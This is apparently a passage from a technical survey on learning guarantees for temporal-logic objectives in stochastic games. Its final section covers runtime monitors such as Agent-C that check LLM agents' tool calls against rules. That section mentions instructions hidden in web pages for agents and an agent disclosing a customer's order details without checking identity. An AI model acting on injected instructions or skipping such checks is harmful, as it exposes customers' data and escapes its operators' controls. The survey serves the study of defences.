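| PAC bound | After a number of samples fixed in advance, the policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ | Whether this training run was one of the unlucky ones |
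| Certificate for a finished policy | In a given model, this policy satisfies the formula with at least a stated probability | Whether the model is right, and whether a better policy exists |
| Measured success rate | The policy succeeded in a certain share of test runs | Longer runs and other opponents |

A designer needs a PAC bound to know, before training starts, how much experience will be enough. For most LTL formulas, no such bound exists unless the designer already knows something about the environment.

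### Why most formulas have no PAC bound

Suppose a courier always takes the short route and the adversary always pushes. If a push never causes a crash, the courier's return is 100 and its satisfaction probability is 1. If one push in a million causes a crash, the return is still above 99.99, but the satisfaction probability is 0 because an endless run eventually includes a crash. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that a small error in the transition probabilities has little effect on discounted return, so a learner can bound the resulting loss. The same error can completely change the probability of satisfying an LTL formula.

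Yang and colleagues proved that a formula is PAC-learnable in every environment if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. PAC-learnability here requires the number of samples to grow at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. The number of samples may also depend on the formula, but not on anything else about the environment.

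The proof uses two MDPs that are mirror images of each other. Both have a starting state *g*, a goal *h* and a trap *q*, and play never leaves *h* or *q* once it arrives. The controller has two actions at *g*, and its task is F *h* (eventually reach *h*).

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First MDP | Moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays at g | Moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays at g |
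| Second MDP | Moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays at g | Moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays at g |

A controller that keeps choosing the right action reaches h with probability 1, but the learner does not know which MDP it is in. The argument has three steps:

1. No policy is good in both MDPs. Under any policy, play eventually leaves g, and the action that leads to h in one MDP leads to q in the other. The policy's two probabilities of reaching h therefore add up to 1. If ε is below 1/2, the policy can be within ε of the best in at most one of them.
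2. Until the learner sees play leave g, its data are equally likely in both MDPs. Whatever it does with them, in at least one of the MDPs it produces a bad policy with probability at least 1/2.
3. Each sample shows play leaving g with probability at most p, so N samples show no exit with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the MDPs, the learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2.

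To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05 this is about 2,300 samples at p = 0.001 and 2.3 million at p = 0.000001. The learner has to fix N without knowing p, and any N is too small for some p. A simulator that can try any action in any state does not help, since the learner may already be taking every sample at g. Wagner and colleagues assume such a simulator in their sample bounds for constrained recurrence, so those bounds must depend on some further property of the MDP.

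The same pair of MDPs, with longer chains of states and different labels, works for every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has a pattern that satisfies it if repeated for ever, but that some continuation would turn into a violation after any number of repetitions, or a pattern that violates it if repeated for ever, but that some continuation would turn into a success after any number of repetitions. The courier's formula has the first kind, since endless deliveries satisfy it but a crash at any time violates it. Yang and colleagues find these patterns in the formula's automaton. If the formula is not a guarantee formula, the automaton has an accepting cycle from which a run can still move to a rejecting one. If it is not a safety formula, the automaton has a rejecting cycle from which a run can still move to an accepting one. A formula that is both a guarantee and a safety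 formula is finitary, so every other formula has at least one of the two patterns.

An MDP is a stochastic game in which the adversary has no choices. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee for every game would also have one for every MDP, so the impossibility result applies to games too.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms (five ways of rewarding acceptance, each combined with three standard learners) on two tasks. The first was F *h* in an MDP from the mirror-image pair, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The second was to reach a goal on a grid with traps, where ordinary cells often held the robot in place. They repeated the training many times and recorded the share of runs that produced a policy within 0.1 of the best. With enough samples this share rose from 0 to 1, but it took more samples when the important transitions were rarer. They describe the required number of samples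 as growing exponentially as p falls. However, they divided p by the same factor at each step, so growth proportional to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential.

### A known smallest probability

The proof depends on transitions that are too rare to observe, so one remedy is to assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, a known value. After n tries of an action, the chance of having missed a particular possible outcome is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, a designer who sees 299 pushes without a crash can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that pushes never cause crashes. Finite data can therefore support a conclusion about an endless run, but only if the assumption is right. If the true crash probability is 0.0001, the courier still has a 97 per cent chance of surviving 299 pushes. It may then keep taking the short route until it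 crashes.

*Statistical model checking* uses simulated runs to estimate the probability that a system has some property. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave the first such algorithm for stochastic games, using a known p_min. The algorithm estimates the highest probability with which the controller can reach a goal, narrowing an interval around that value as samples arrive.

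For example, suppose an action leads either to the goal or to a dead end, and five samples show one goal and four dead ends. With an error tolerance of 10 per cent, the observed dead-end frequency of 0.8 could be too high by up to 0.48. The probability of a dead end is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the value is at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the margin is below 0.05.

Loops need separate treatment. If every state in a loop has an upper bound of 1, each state's bound seems to justify the next, even though a run that stays in the loop forever never reaches the goal. When the adversary has no reason to leave the loop, the algorithm lowers these bounds to the value of the controller's best exit, or to 0 if the controller has none. It first needs enough samples to be confident that it has not missed an exit, and it calculates that number using p_min.

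Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for up to 30 minutes on each benchmark. The table gives the width of the final interval for the games.

| Game | States | Only p_min known | Number of outcomes of each action also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud-5 | 8,842 | 0.049 | 0.0003 |
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 0.86 | 0 |
| mdsm, first property | 62,245 | 1 | 0.096 |
| mdsm, second property | 62,245 | 1 | 0.0006 |
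| team-form-3 | 12,476 | 1 | 0 |

An interval of width 1 runs from 0 to 1, so it is always correct but gives no information. The guarantee is *best-effort*, meaning that the user can stop at any time and get an interval that is correct with the chosen confidence, but cannot know beforehand how wide it will be. Ashok and colleagues also prove that a suitable schedule of simulations reaches any chosen width, but the schedule is far too long to run. With p_min alone, only one of the five game intervals became narrow. The results improved greatly when the algorithm was also given the number of outcomes for each action, because it could then tell when it had seen them all.

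The proof holds against an adversary if the learner can choose the adversary's actions during the simulations or if the adversary plays fairly, but it covers only the task of reaching a goal. That would be enough for all of LTL in an MDP, where the problem reduces to reaching a state from which the controller can win almost surely, but in a game the same reduction can give the wrong value.

When p_min is unknown, a learner can guess it. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do this in stages for MDPs. At stage k, the learner sets its guess for p_min, its allowed error and its allowed failure probability all to 1/2ᵏ. If the true p_min is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards, and each later stage has a valid PAC guarantee. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages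 fail. Eventually the allowed error is also smaller than the gap in value between the best deterministic memoryless policy and the next best, so any such policy within the allowed error must be optimal.

With probability 1, the learner therefore produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards. That stage depends on p_min and the gap, both unknown, so a user cannot tell whether the learner has reached it. The result is stronger than ordinary convergence, but it is not a PAC bound.

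### How long a run takes to settle

A designer who does not know the smallest probability may still know roughly how quickly the system settles into its long-run behaviour. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) assumes a bound on the *mixing time* T of the best policy. After T steps, the probability that the policy has reached a set of states where it can win for certain is within ε of the probability that it ever does.

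The learner estimates every transition probability to within ε/(NT), where N is the number of states. Over T steps, errors of this size change any policy's probability of success by at most ε. Choosing a policy from the learned model instead of the true one then lowers the probability of success by at most 2ε, and ignoring everything after step T lowers it by at most another ε, so the learned policy is within 3ε of the best. The number of samples needed is polynomial in N, T, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. It does not depend on the size of the automaton, which the learner does not have to estimate, although a harder formula may increase T.

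In a test with eight states and an allowed error of 0.01, the learner had found the optimal policy after 204,468 steps but met its stopping condition only after 274,968. With an allowed error of 0.05, it stopped after 55,321 steps with one wrong action, which lowered the success probability from 0.2245 to 0.22, less than a tenth of the loss the guarantee allowed.

Knowing the mixing time T is not enough, as Perez and colleagues show with an example adapted from Alur and co-authors. In a safe state, one action always stays there and the other leaves with probability p. The best policy always takes the first action, so its mixing time does not depend on p, but the learner needs on the order of 1/p samples to tell the actions apart. Fu and Topcu write that their learner identifies the transition graph once it has sampled every state often enough, but here it could easily miss the transition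 out of the safe state. Perez and colleagues therefore list the graph among the inputs that Fu and Topcu's method must be given in advance.

Perez and colleagues avoid this requirement by considering the slowest policy as well as the best. They define a policy's *recurrence time* as the number of steps within which a run visits every state of some recurrent component twice with probability at least 1 − ε, and they take the largest value over all deterministic memoryless policies. In the example, a policy that keeps choosing the risky action has a recurrence time of about 3,000 steps if p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05. A known upper bound on the recurrence time therefore also limits how rare the exit can be.

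Their algorithm resembles R-MAX. It assumes that any action with too few samples leads to certain success, follows the best policy in this optimistic model for T steps, and then restarts. Here T is now the recurrence time. The algorithm stops when it has enough samples of every action that its policy can reach within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

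T can be enormous. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound based on p_min, but for ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that bound is about 600 billion steps. The guarantee is useful only when a designer has a better estimate of T from knowledge of the particular system. It also covers only MDPs, as does Fu and Topcu's guarantee. Fu and Topcu left two-player games to future work.

An adversary complicates any such time limit because it may be able to stall. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) gives an example in which the adversary can either end the game at once, which gives the controller a 0.8 chance of reaching the goal, or wait, which moves play to the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. If the adversary waits forever, the controller wins with probability 1, so the adversary should end the game. But if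 the game stops after 100 steps, waiting leaves the controller with a chance below 0.1 and looks far better for the adversary. A learner that studied only this short version would choose the wrong action for the adversary.

Asadi and colleagues measure the time needed with the *expected conditional distance*. For each adversary policy, they take the controller's best replies and pick the one that reaches the goal fastest on average, counting only runs that reach it. The distance is the largest of these average times, which is 1,001 in the example. Given an upper limit L on this distance, a learner can stop the game after 2(L + 1)/ε steps, which changes the game's value by at most ε/2, and then learn good actions backwards from the last step.

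This gives a PAC guarantee for reaching a goal in turn-based stochastic games, with a number of samples that grows as

|S|³ L⁷ |A|/ε¹⁰,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound is polynomial but very large. For four states, three actions, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the expression is about 2 × 10¹⁹, and halving ε multiplies it by about a thousand. The proof covers an adversary that learns alongside the controller, with each player running its own half of a pair of algorithms.

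### Deadlines and discounted logics

A designer can also change the specification. "Never crash in the first 1,000 rounds" is finitary, so it needs no assumption about rare transitions. Yang and colleagues run the formula's automaton alongside the MDP and give a reward of 1 when it accepts. An existing algorithm for fixed-length tasks then finds a near-optimal policy, with a number of samples that grows no faster than the fourth power of the deadline H. LTL is clumsy for this purpose because "*a* holds for 100 steps" becomes a formula with 100 terms. Researchers have designed more compact languages for tasks with deadlines.

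This approach also extends to games. In the product game, satisfying a finitary formula means reaching an accepting state within H steps. Asadi and colleagues prove a PAC bound for this task, again with both players taking part in the learning. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives a PAC bound for two players who move simultaneously. One learner must control both players and know which transitions are possible. The number of runs needed grows as H⁴/(pε²), where p is the smallest probability of reaching any relevant combination of state and actions.

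A formula with a deadline may suit the designer better than the original. If a push causes a crash once in a billion times, a courier that always takes the short route survives 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999999 and earns a return of almost 100, but it satisfies "never crash" with probability 0. The finitary formula covers only the first 1,000 rounds, however, so a courier that crashes in round 1,001 still satisfies it.

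Discounted temporal logics replace the fixed deadline with a random one. In geometric LTL (GLTL), which Littman and co-authors introduced in 2017, each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps. For example, F₀.₀₁ *goal* requires the run to reach the goal before the operator expires, which has a 0.01 chance of happening at each step.

This removes the difficulty in the mirror-image MDPs. If p is 0.0001, the right action has only about a 0.01 probability of reaching h before time runs out. The wrong action therefore lowers the score by at most that much. With ε = 0.1, both actions count as near-optimal, so the learner no longer has to find the rare transition.

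Like discounted rewards for acceptance, the score may be higher for a fast but risky policy than for a slow one that always succeeds. With an expiry rate of 0.01, a policy that always reaches the goal after 50 steps scores about 0.61, while one that reaches it immediately with probability 0.9, and otherwise never does, scores 0.9. With a rate of 0.001, the slow policy scores about 0.95 and ranks first, as it does under F *goal*.

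Yang and colleagues left the learnability of GLTL and similar logics to future research. They conjectured that schemes which reward acceptance are PAC-learnable for any fixed setting of their parameters. Such a guarantee would cover how close a learner is to the best discounted return, but not whether the discounting is weak enough for that return to reflect the formula. Their discussion concerns MDPs, so it does not establish learnability against an adversary.

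### Checking a finished policy

After training, a designer needs a guarantee only for the policy, not for the learner that produced it. If a model of the game is available, fixing the policy in the product game leaves an MDP where only the adversary makes choices. A model checker such as PRISM can then compute the lowest satisfaction probability that any adversary can force. The result applies to endless runs and to adversaries with memory, and it does not depend on how the policy was trained. A method with no PAC bound can still produce a policy with a satisfaction probability of 1.

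As with a shield, the result holds only if the model is correct. It also does not show how much better another policy could be. Finding that out requires solving the whole game.

A neural network adds little difficulty when the game has finitely many states, since a program can run the network on each product state and list the actions it chooses. Continuous states are much harder because a PAC bound that grows with the number of states gives no guarantee when that number is infinite, and a model checker cannot list the states one by one.

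One approach is to divide the state space into cells small enough that the labels are the same throughout each cell. The program then lets the adversary choose the exact position within a cell, along with any action the network might take there. This gives the adversary more power than it has in the real game, so the computed probability is a lower limit on the true worst case. To include every possible action, the program must bound the network's output over the whole cell, not just test it at a few points. Large cells can make the lower limit 0 even for a good policy, while small cells soon become too numerous. A quadcopter's position, orientation and rates of movement take twelve numbers to describe, so dividing each into ten intervals would give a trillion cells.

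Without a model, the designer has to rely on test runs. If both players follow fixed memoryless policies in the product, play is a Markov chain. In the simple test that Perez and colleagues describe for this case, the designer simulates runs as long as the chain's recurrence time and counts those that end in an accepting cycle. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the satisfaction probability to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. If the runs are shorter than the recurrence time, adding more runs does not correct the error.

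Such an estimate also applies only to the opponent in the test. For example, the courier might always take the short route and train against an adversary that pushes once in a hundred trips on average.

| What the designer asks | Probability of no crash |
|---|---|
| 20 rounds against the training opponent | 0.98 |
| 20 rounds against an adversary that always pushes | 0.12 |
| Endless play against either opponent | 0 |

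Testing a controller against one adversary policy can give an upper bound on its worst-case performance, but not a lower bound. Training a stronger opponent improves the test because it may expose a flaw that a weaker one missed. If it finds none, the controller may be good, or the opponent may not have learned how to attack it.

An opponent can also hide its best moves during training. Asadi and colleagues describe a game in which the adversary moves first and has an extra action that lets the controller reach the goal immediately. If the adversary always chooses that action during training, the controller wins every run but learns nothing about the rest of the game, where the adversary will play later. No learning algorithm can give a PAC guarantee against such an opponent, so the positive results for games assume either that the learner can choose the adversary's moves or that both players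 learn together.

For a safety requirement in a finite game, a designer with a simulator can account for every adversary instead of testing against just one. Once a deterministic controller policy is fixed, finding the most damaging adversary is a reachability problem in an MDP, with a crash as the goal. If p_min is known, Ashok and colleagues' algorithm can put an upper limit on the adversary's best chance of causing a crash. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives a lower limit on the probability of staying safe against every adversary, which is correct with the chosen confidence but may be 0 on a hard problem.

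## Hidden information, simultaneous moves and opponents with aims of their own

The guarantees for turn-based games assume that the players alternate, that both see the current state, and that the adversary wants only to make the controller fail. These assumptions often don't hold. A drone and an attacker who interferes with its controls act at the same moment, a robot with a poor camera has to guess where it is, and the other drivers around a self-driving car usually want to get home rather than cause a crash.

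### Simultaneous moves

Suppose the courier comes to a fork and picks the left or right lane at the same moment as the adversary blocks one of them. If the courier picks the open lane, it reaches the customer. Otherwise it returns to the fork and both choose again. This is the game of matching pennies, repeated until the courier wins a round.

A courier that always goes left never arrives, because the adversary always blocks the left lane. Every other deterministic policy also fails, because an adversary that knows the policy can predict and block each choice. A courier that tosses a fair coin gets through with probability 1/2 in each round, whatever the adversary does, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. If the adversary saw the courier's choice before blocking a lane, as in a turn-based game, it could stop every attempt, and randomizing would not help.

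Simultaneous moves can also leave the controller without an optimal policy. Suppose the courier must cross a bridge where the adversary has set a trap that works only once. Each round, the courier waits or runs while the adversary watches or springs the trap.

| | Adversary watches | Adversary springs the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Courier waits | Nothing changes | The trap is spent and the courier crosses safely |
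| Courier runs | The courier crosses safely | The courier crashes |

A courier that runs with probability ε in each round crosses with probability at least 1 − ε. If the adversary only watches, the courier eventually runs and crosses. If the adversary springs the trap, the courier is running at that moment with probability ε. The courier can bring its chance of crossing as close to 1 as it likes by making ε small.

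The value of the game is therefore 1, but no policy achieves it. A courier that never runs waits forever if the adversary only watches. Under any other policy, there is a first round in which the courier runs with positive probability, and the adversary can spring the trap in that round.

The problem gets worse if the courier must keep delivering forever and each delivery requires crossing a new bridge with a new trap. A memoryless courier runs with the same probability ε at every bridge. The adversary can spring each trap immediately, so the courier eventually crashes with probability 1. A courier that counts bridges can run with probability ε/2 per round at the first, ε/4 at the second, and so on, halving each time. Its total risk is at most ε, so it satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − ε. In a turn-based parity game, however, the controller always has an optimal memoryless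 policy.

### An adversary that studies the policy first

Attackers can often watch a system for a long time before they act. Niu and Clark (2019), in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the controller commits to a policy and the adversary sees it before choosing its own. The two then act simultaneously at each step, so the adversary knows the probabilities in the controller's policy but not which action the controller will draw next. At the fork, knowing that the courier tosses a fair coin doesn't help the adversary. Against a strictly hostile opponent, the worst case is the same as before.

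Niu and Clark consider only policies that depend on the current state of the product game. They compute the value v(s) of each state by repeatedly applying

v(s) = max over μ, min over τ, of Σ μ(u) τ(w) P(s, u, w, s′) v(s′),

where μ and τ are the players' probabilities for their actions u and w, and the sum runs over both actions and the next state s′. Each update solves a small matching-pennies problem at one state.

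The method has gaps in general games. At the endless series of bridges, every policy it considers has a satisfaction probability of 0, although a courier that counts can come close to 1. Niu and Clark also equate satisfying the formula with reaching a region where the controller can win for certain, which can give the wrong value even in turn-based games. Their test for such a region relies on connections that the adversary can refuse to use. It would accept a courier that always waits at the bridges, because a sprung trap would let the courier across, but the adversary can defeat this courier by only watching.

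These gaps may matter less in the drone experiments, where the controls are stronger than the attack and the attacker cannot hold the drone in place. In the first experiment, a drone on a grid of 400 cells had to visit three places in order, return home and stay there, without hitting an obstacle. The policy satisfied the formula with probability between 0.49 and 0.90 across eight starting points. A policy designed without accounting for the attacker satisfied it with probability between 0.17 and 0.61 under attack.

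When the adversary can make the whole specification fail, Niu and Clark relax the safety part. The controller first maximises the probability of satisfying the rest, then minimises the average number of safety violations per completed cycle. In the second experiment, a drone had to keep patrolling three regions, with a penalty of 20 for each violation. The average penalty per patrol was 23.90, compared with 40.52 for the policy that ignored the attacker. That is 41 per cent lower (the paper reports 28.67 per cent), but the drone still averaged about 1.2 violations per patrol.

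### Hidden states

A controller that cannot see the state has to combine evidence over time. Suppose half of all bridges are sound, and the courier's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. After one "sound" reading, the probability that the bridge is sound is 0.8. After two, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A courier that uses only its latest reading can't wait for a second one, because it can't tell the second from the first.

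With one player and known probabilities, the controller can summarise its history as a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and update it after every action and observation. If an adversary can damage the bridge after one reading and before the next, the correct belief depends on the adversary's policy, which the controller doesn't know. When states are hidden, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy exists that reaches a goal with more than a given probability, even without an adversary.

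Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications*, limit both players to *finite-state controllers*, which have a fixed number of memory states. When a controller in memory state g receives observation o, it draws its next memory state g′ and its action u with probability μ(g′, u | g, o). Combining the game, the formula's automaton and two fixed controllers gives a Markov chain, so a program can calculate the probability of satisfying the formula exactly.

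Finding good controllers is harder. The search first determines which transitions each controller may use, so that the combined chain has a recurrent component that satisfies the formula. Any solution this step returns is correct, but it can miss solutions that exist. On a three-by-two grid where the goal was reachable with certainty from every safe cell, it could report failure when the controllers were small. Later steps adjust the probabilities and add memory states, but they guarantee only a local equilibrium, where the method's own adjustments bring no further improvement although a very different controller might. The designer must also know how many memory states the adversary has, because the result doesn't cover an adversary with more.

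Another weakness is that the step that calculates values chooses action probabilities for each true state and only afterwards converts them into a policy based on observations, which may be impossible. Suppose a controller should always turn left in one place and always right in another, and its sensor identifies the place correctly 80 per cent of the time. The best it can do is turn left with probability 0.8 in the first place and 0.2 in the second. The calculated value can therefore be higher than any controller that relies on observations can achieve.

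Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-four grid, where the controller had to keep returning to a target and avoid obstacles. The table gives satisfaction probabilities.

| Controller's memory states | Designed without an attacker, no attack | Same policy under attack | Designed for attack, attacker with 1 memory state | Designed for attack, attacker with 2 memory states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
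| 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Preparing for the attacker made a large difference, but extra memory added only 0.03 to 0.06, while the standard deviations over 100 trials ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

### Agents that share a goal

Agents that each have a formula can be made to cooperate. In Hammond, Abate and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), a team maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying several LTL formulas. The team's joint policy is like one player's policy in an MDP, so the learner can use limit-deterministic automata, although these automata can fail against an opponent.

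The ALMANAC algorithm discounts only at accepting states, as eventual discounting does. It updates states only after they lead to a reward, which stops states in a loop without rewards from inflating each other's estimates.

If each agent learns and stores only its own policy, the team converges to near a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Such an equilibrium can be far from the best outcome. Suppose two couriers succeed with probability 0.5 if both go north, 1 if both go south, and 0 if they separate. Both going north is an equilibrium, because a courier who switches alone lowers the probability of success to 0. If every agent instead learns the whole joint policy and all share the same random numbers, the team converges to near the best joint policy, but this takes more memory and computation.

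Hammond and colleagues ran the algorithm for 5,000 episodes on random games with up to five agents and one or two formulas, then used PRISM to compare the results with the true optimum. The largest games they could check had 512 states. The average errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.54, with about three quarters between 0.1 and 0.3, and the largest occurred in games with only two states. The convergence theorem applies to unlimited training, so it doesn't rule out such errors after 5,000 episodes.

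### Equilibria between agents with different goals

*Rational synthesis* assumes that the other agents pursue their own goals and looks for policies that form an equilibrium. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that this is usually less conservative than preparing for everything the other agents could do. They give each agent a formula about a finite episode and a required probability of satisfying it. They then look for an approximate equilibrium in which a chosen agent meets its requirement. In such an equilibrium, no agent could raise its probability of satisfying its formula by more than 0.05 by changing only its own policy.

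A game with a fixed time limit always has an equilibrium, but it may not have one that meets the requirement. Adalat and colleagues prove convergence for Nash-Q learning, which solves a small game at each state and uses the equilibrium payoffs as that state's value. If the small game has several equilibria, a tiny error in the estimates can change which one the learner selects. The theorem therefore requires the selected payoffs to change continuously with the estimates near their true values.

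They tested several learning algorithms on eight games. Nash-Q finished only on the simplest, a repeated stag hunt, and timed out after 96 hours on the other seven, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover the policies learned in those games. For each game, they selected the algorithm and agent with the highest satisfaction probability and re-estimated that probability over 1,000 new episodes per training run. The new estimate was above 0.9 in six games, 0.817 in one and 0.503 in another, and it exceeded the required probability in all eight.

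To check whether the policies were stable, the researchers trained each agent further while holding the others fixed, and added up the improvements. The total was below 0.05 in seven games but 0.206 in Commons Harvest, where players gather apples. This test can miss improvements, and the researchers' own figures suggest that it did in a game where a guard tries to catch an intruder. A separate calculation showed that the guard can secure a success probability of about 0.130 and that the intruder can hold it to that level. At any approximate equilibrium, the guard's success probability should therefore be between 0.080 and 0.180, so its requirement of 0.3 is impossible to meet there. But the learned intruder escaped with an estimated probability of 1.000. If the guard may use any policy, it could gain about 0.13 by changing its own, yet the stability test measured an improvement of 0.000.

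### Goals that the designer has not ranked

A designer may be unable to say which of two outcomes is better. Suppose a drone can deliver medicine to clinic A or clinic B, and the designer prefers either delivery to bringing the medicine back but cannot compare the clinics. Equal rewards for the clinics would not represent this, because even a slightly faster delivery to A would then beat a delivery to B, while the designer may still be undecided.

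Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, study two players with opposite preferences of this kind. The goals are formulas about finite runs, and the players act simultaneously. Under their solution concept, *non-dominated almost-sure winning*, a player's strategy guarantees with probability 1 an outcome that is not worse than any other the player could guarantee. If the drone can guarantee a delivery to A but not to B, it should deliver to A.

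Kulkarni and colleagues show that such policies form a Nash equilibrium when the players are risk-averse, and illustrate the concept with a drone delivery example. The concept is cautious because it relies on certainty. A drone that could guarantee only the medicine's return would not try a route with a 99 per cent chance of delivery if failure meant losing the medicine.

### Trusting others to keep their constraints

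*Assume-guarantee* methods rely on limited assumptions about the other agents. In Kalagarla, Low and colleagues' *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024), two agents share a reward, and each has its own formula about a finite run. Each agent assumes that the other satisfies its formula with at least a stated probability. It maximises its worst-case reward against the other agent's policies that fit this assumption, while satisfying its own formula with high probability.

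Suppose a main road gives a reward of 10 if another car stops at its red light and 0 if it doesn't, while a detour always gives 6. Without any assumption about the other car, the main road's worst-case reward is 0, so the controller takes the detour. If the other car stops with probability at least 0.95, the main road's expected reward is at least 9.5.

The method also makes planning require less computation. A joint plan for two agents with 100 states and four actions each, and a joint automaton with four states, has 640,000 unknowns per time step. Kalagarla and colleagues instead solve a smaller linear program for each agent, and each agent then needs to observe only its own state. In two case studies, this approach reduced problem size and running time by an order of magnitude while keeping the reward close to the best possible.

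Neither agent can affect how the other moves, so an agent still satisfies its own formula if the other breaks its promise. Only the lower bound on reward depends on the other agent keeping its promise. But each formula describes only one agent's run, so neither can express "don't collide with the other car". A designer would have to discourage collisions through the shared reward, without a separate limit on their probability.

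### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Designing a policy for the worst opponent protects against every opponent policy the model allows, including ones the designer never thought of. The results from Ramasubramanian and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this protection reduces the chance of success when nobody attacks. With one memory state, the policy designed for attack succeeds with probability 0.53 in the worst case. It should do at least as well without an attack, because the adversary can choose not to attack. The policy designed without an attacker succeeds with probability 0.69 without an attack and 0.35 under attack. Even if the cautious policy did no better without an attack than under one, it would be the better choice whenever an attack was more than about 47 per cent likely. Neither Ramasubramanian and colleagues nor Niu and Clark report how their cautious policies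 perform without an attack, so the break-even point could be lower.

The worst case can also make a feasible task look impossible. In the stag hunt, Adalat and colleagues require both players to hunt stag twice in a row and never choose differently afterwards. A hostile partner can hunt hare every time, so the worst-case satisfaction probability is 0. Two learners that shared this goal reached an estimated satisfaction probability of 1.000. But both players always hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since neither can succeed by changing alone, so equilibrium reasoning alone doesn't guarantee success.

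An equilibrium also protects the controller only if the designer is right about what the others want. Suppose the driver on the short road risks wrecking its own van whenever it pushes the courier, and wants above all to avoid a wreck. It will never push, so the courier can take the short route forever, satisfy its formula and earn 100 instead of about 50. A driver that risks nothing by pushing can push on every trip in equilibrium, because it wouldn't gain by stopping.

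A controller may earn a high reward against a mostly harmless opponent and still fail an endless safety requirement, because even rare pushes eventually cause a crash. One compromise is to enforce safety against every opponent and use a milder model of the opponent only for reward. At the red light, where a wrong guess only lowers the reward, this lets the controller earn 9.5 instead of 6. It doesn't help the courier, because the short route brings both the extra reward and the risk of a crash.

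## Temporal constraints on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose tool calls, such as database lookups, emails or payments. The model is the policy and the tool calls are its actions. The adversary may be a customer who lies, or someone who hides instructions for the agent in a web page. Nobody has a transition graph of what such people will type, so a designer cannot compute the winning states in advance. Designers often use a simpler kind of shield, a monitor that checks each proposed call against the record of earlier calls and blocks it if it would break a rule. The monitor needs the record because a single call rarely looks dangerous. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deletion that is harmful only because nobody approved it.

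### Checking each call against the history

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Kamath, Zhang and colleagues present Agent-C, a monitor they built and tested on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The shop requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, an agent with a different safety system looked up a customer's order and disclosed the details without checking who was asking.

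Agent-C's rules combine a few templates. *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, *Exists* requires some call to happen, and *Seq* requires two calls in a given order. *Before* and *After* require one call to precede or follow another. In simplified notation, a rule against refunds to unidentified customers is

Before(refund(order = x), True, identify(email = e), output = owner of x).

"True" means the rule covers every refund. The last part requires an earlier identification call that returned the owner of this order. Without the data, the rule is the LTL formula (¬*refund* U *identified*) ∨ G ¬*refund*.

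When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It reads any database facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
2. It adds the call to the history and translates the history and the rules into logical formulas.
3. It asks a solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold together, whether some continuation of this history satisfies every rule.
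4. If so, the tool runs and its output joins the history. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C makes a call that only records an error message, which the model receives before its next attempt. If the model tries to end the session while a rule still requires some action, Agent-C marks the session as ending in error.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant history stays compliant after every call that Agent-C allows, and that every session that ends normally satisfies all the rules. They assume that no other process changes the database in the meantime. The theorem does not guarantee that a session ends normally or that the customer gets what they wanted.

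"Compliant" means only that some continuation would satisfy the rules, which is weaker than requiring that the agent can satisfy them whatever an adversary does. Suppose one rule requires a charge after every shipment, and another requires a successful card check before every charge. Agent-C would let the agent ship first, because the card check might still succeed. If the card then fails every time, the agent can no longer comply. A shield that kept play inside the winning states would block the shipment until the check had succeeded. The refund rule doesn't have this problem, because an agent can always obey it by issuing no refund.

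### Safe calls and unfinished tasks

Because the agent can satisfy the refund rule by doing nothing, the rule does not ensure that the agent issues a refund. The table compares this rule with the requirement that the customer eventually receives one.

| History | No refund before identification | A refund eventually |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a refund | Intact | Pending |
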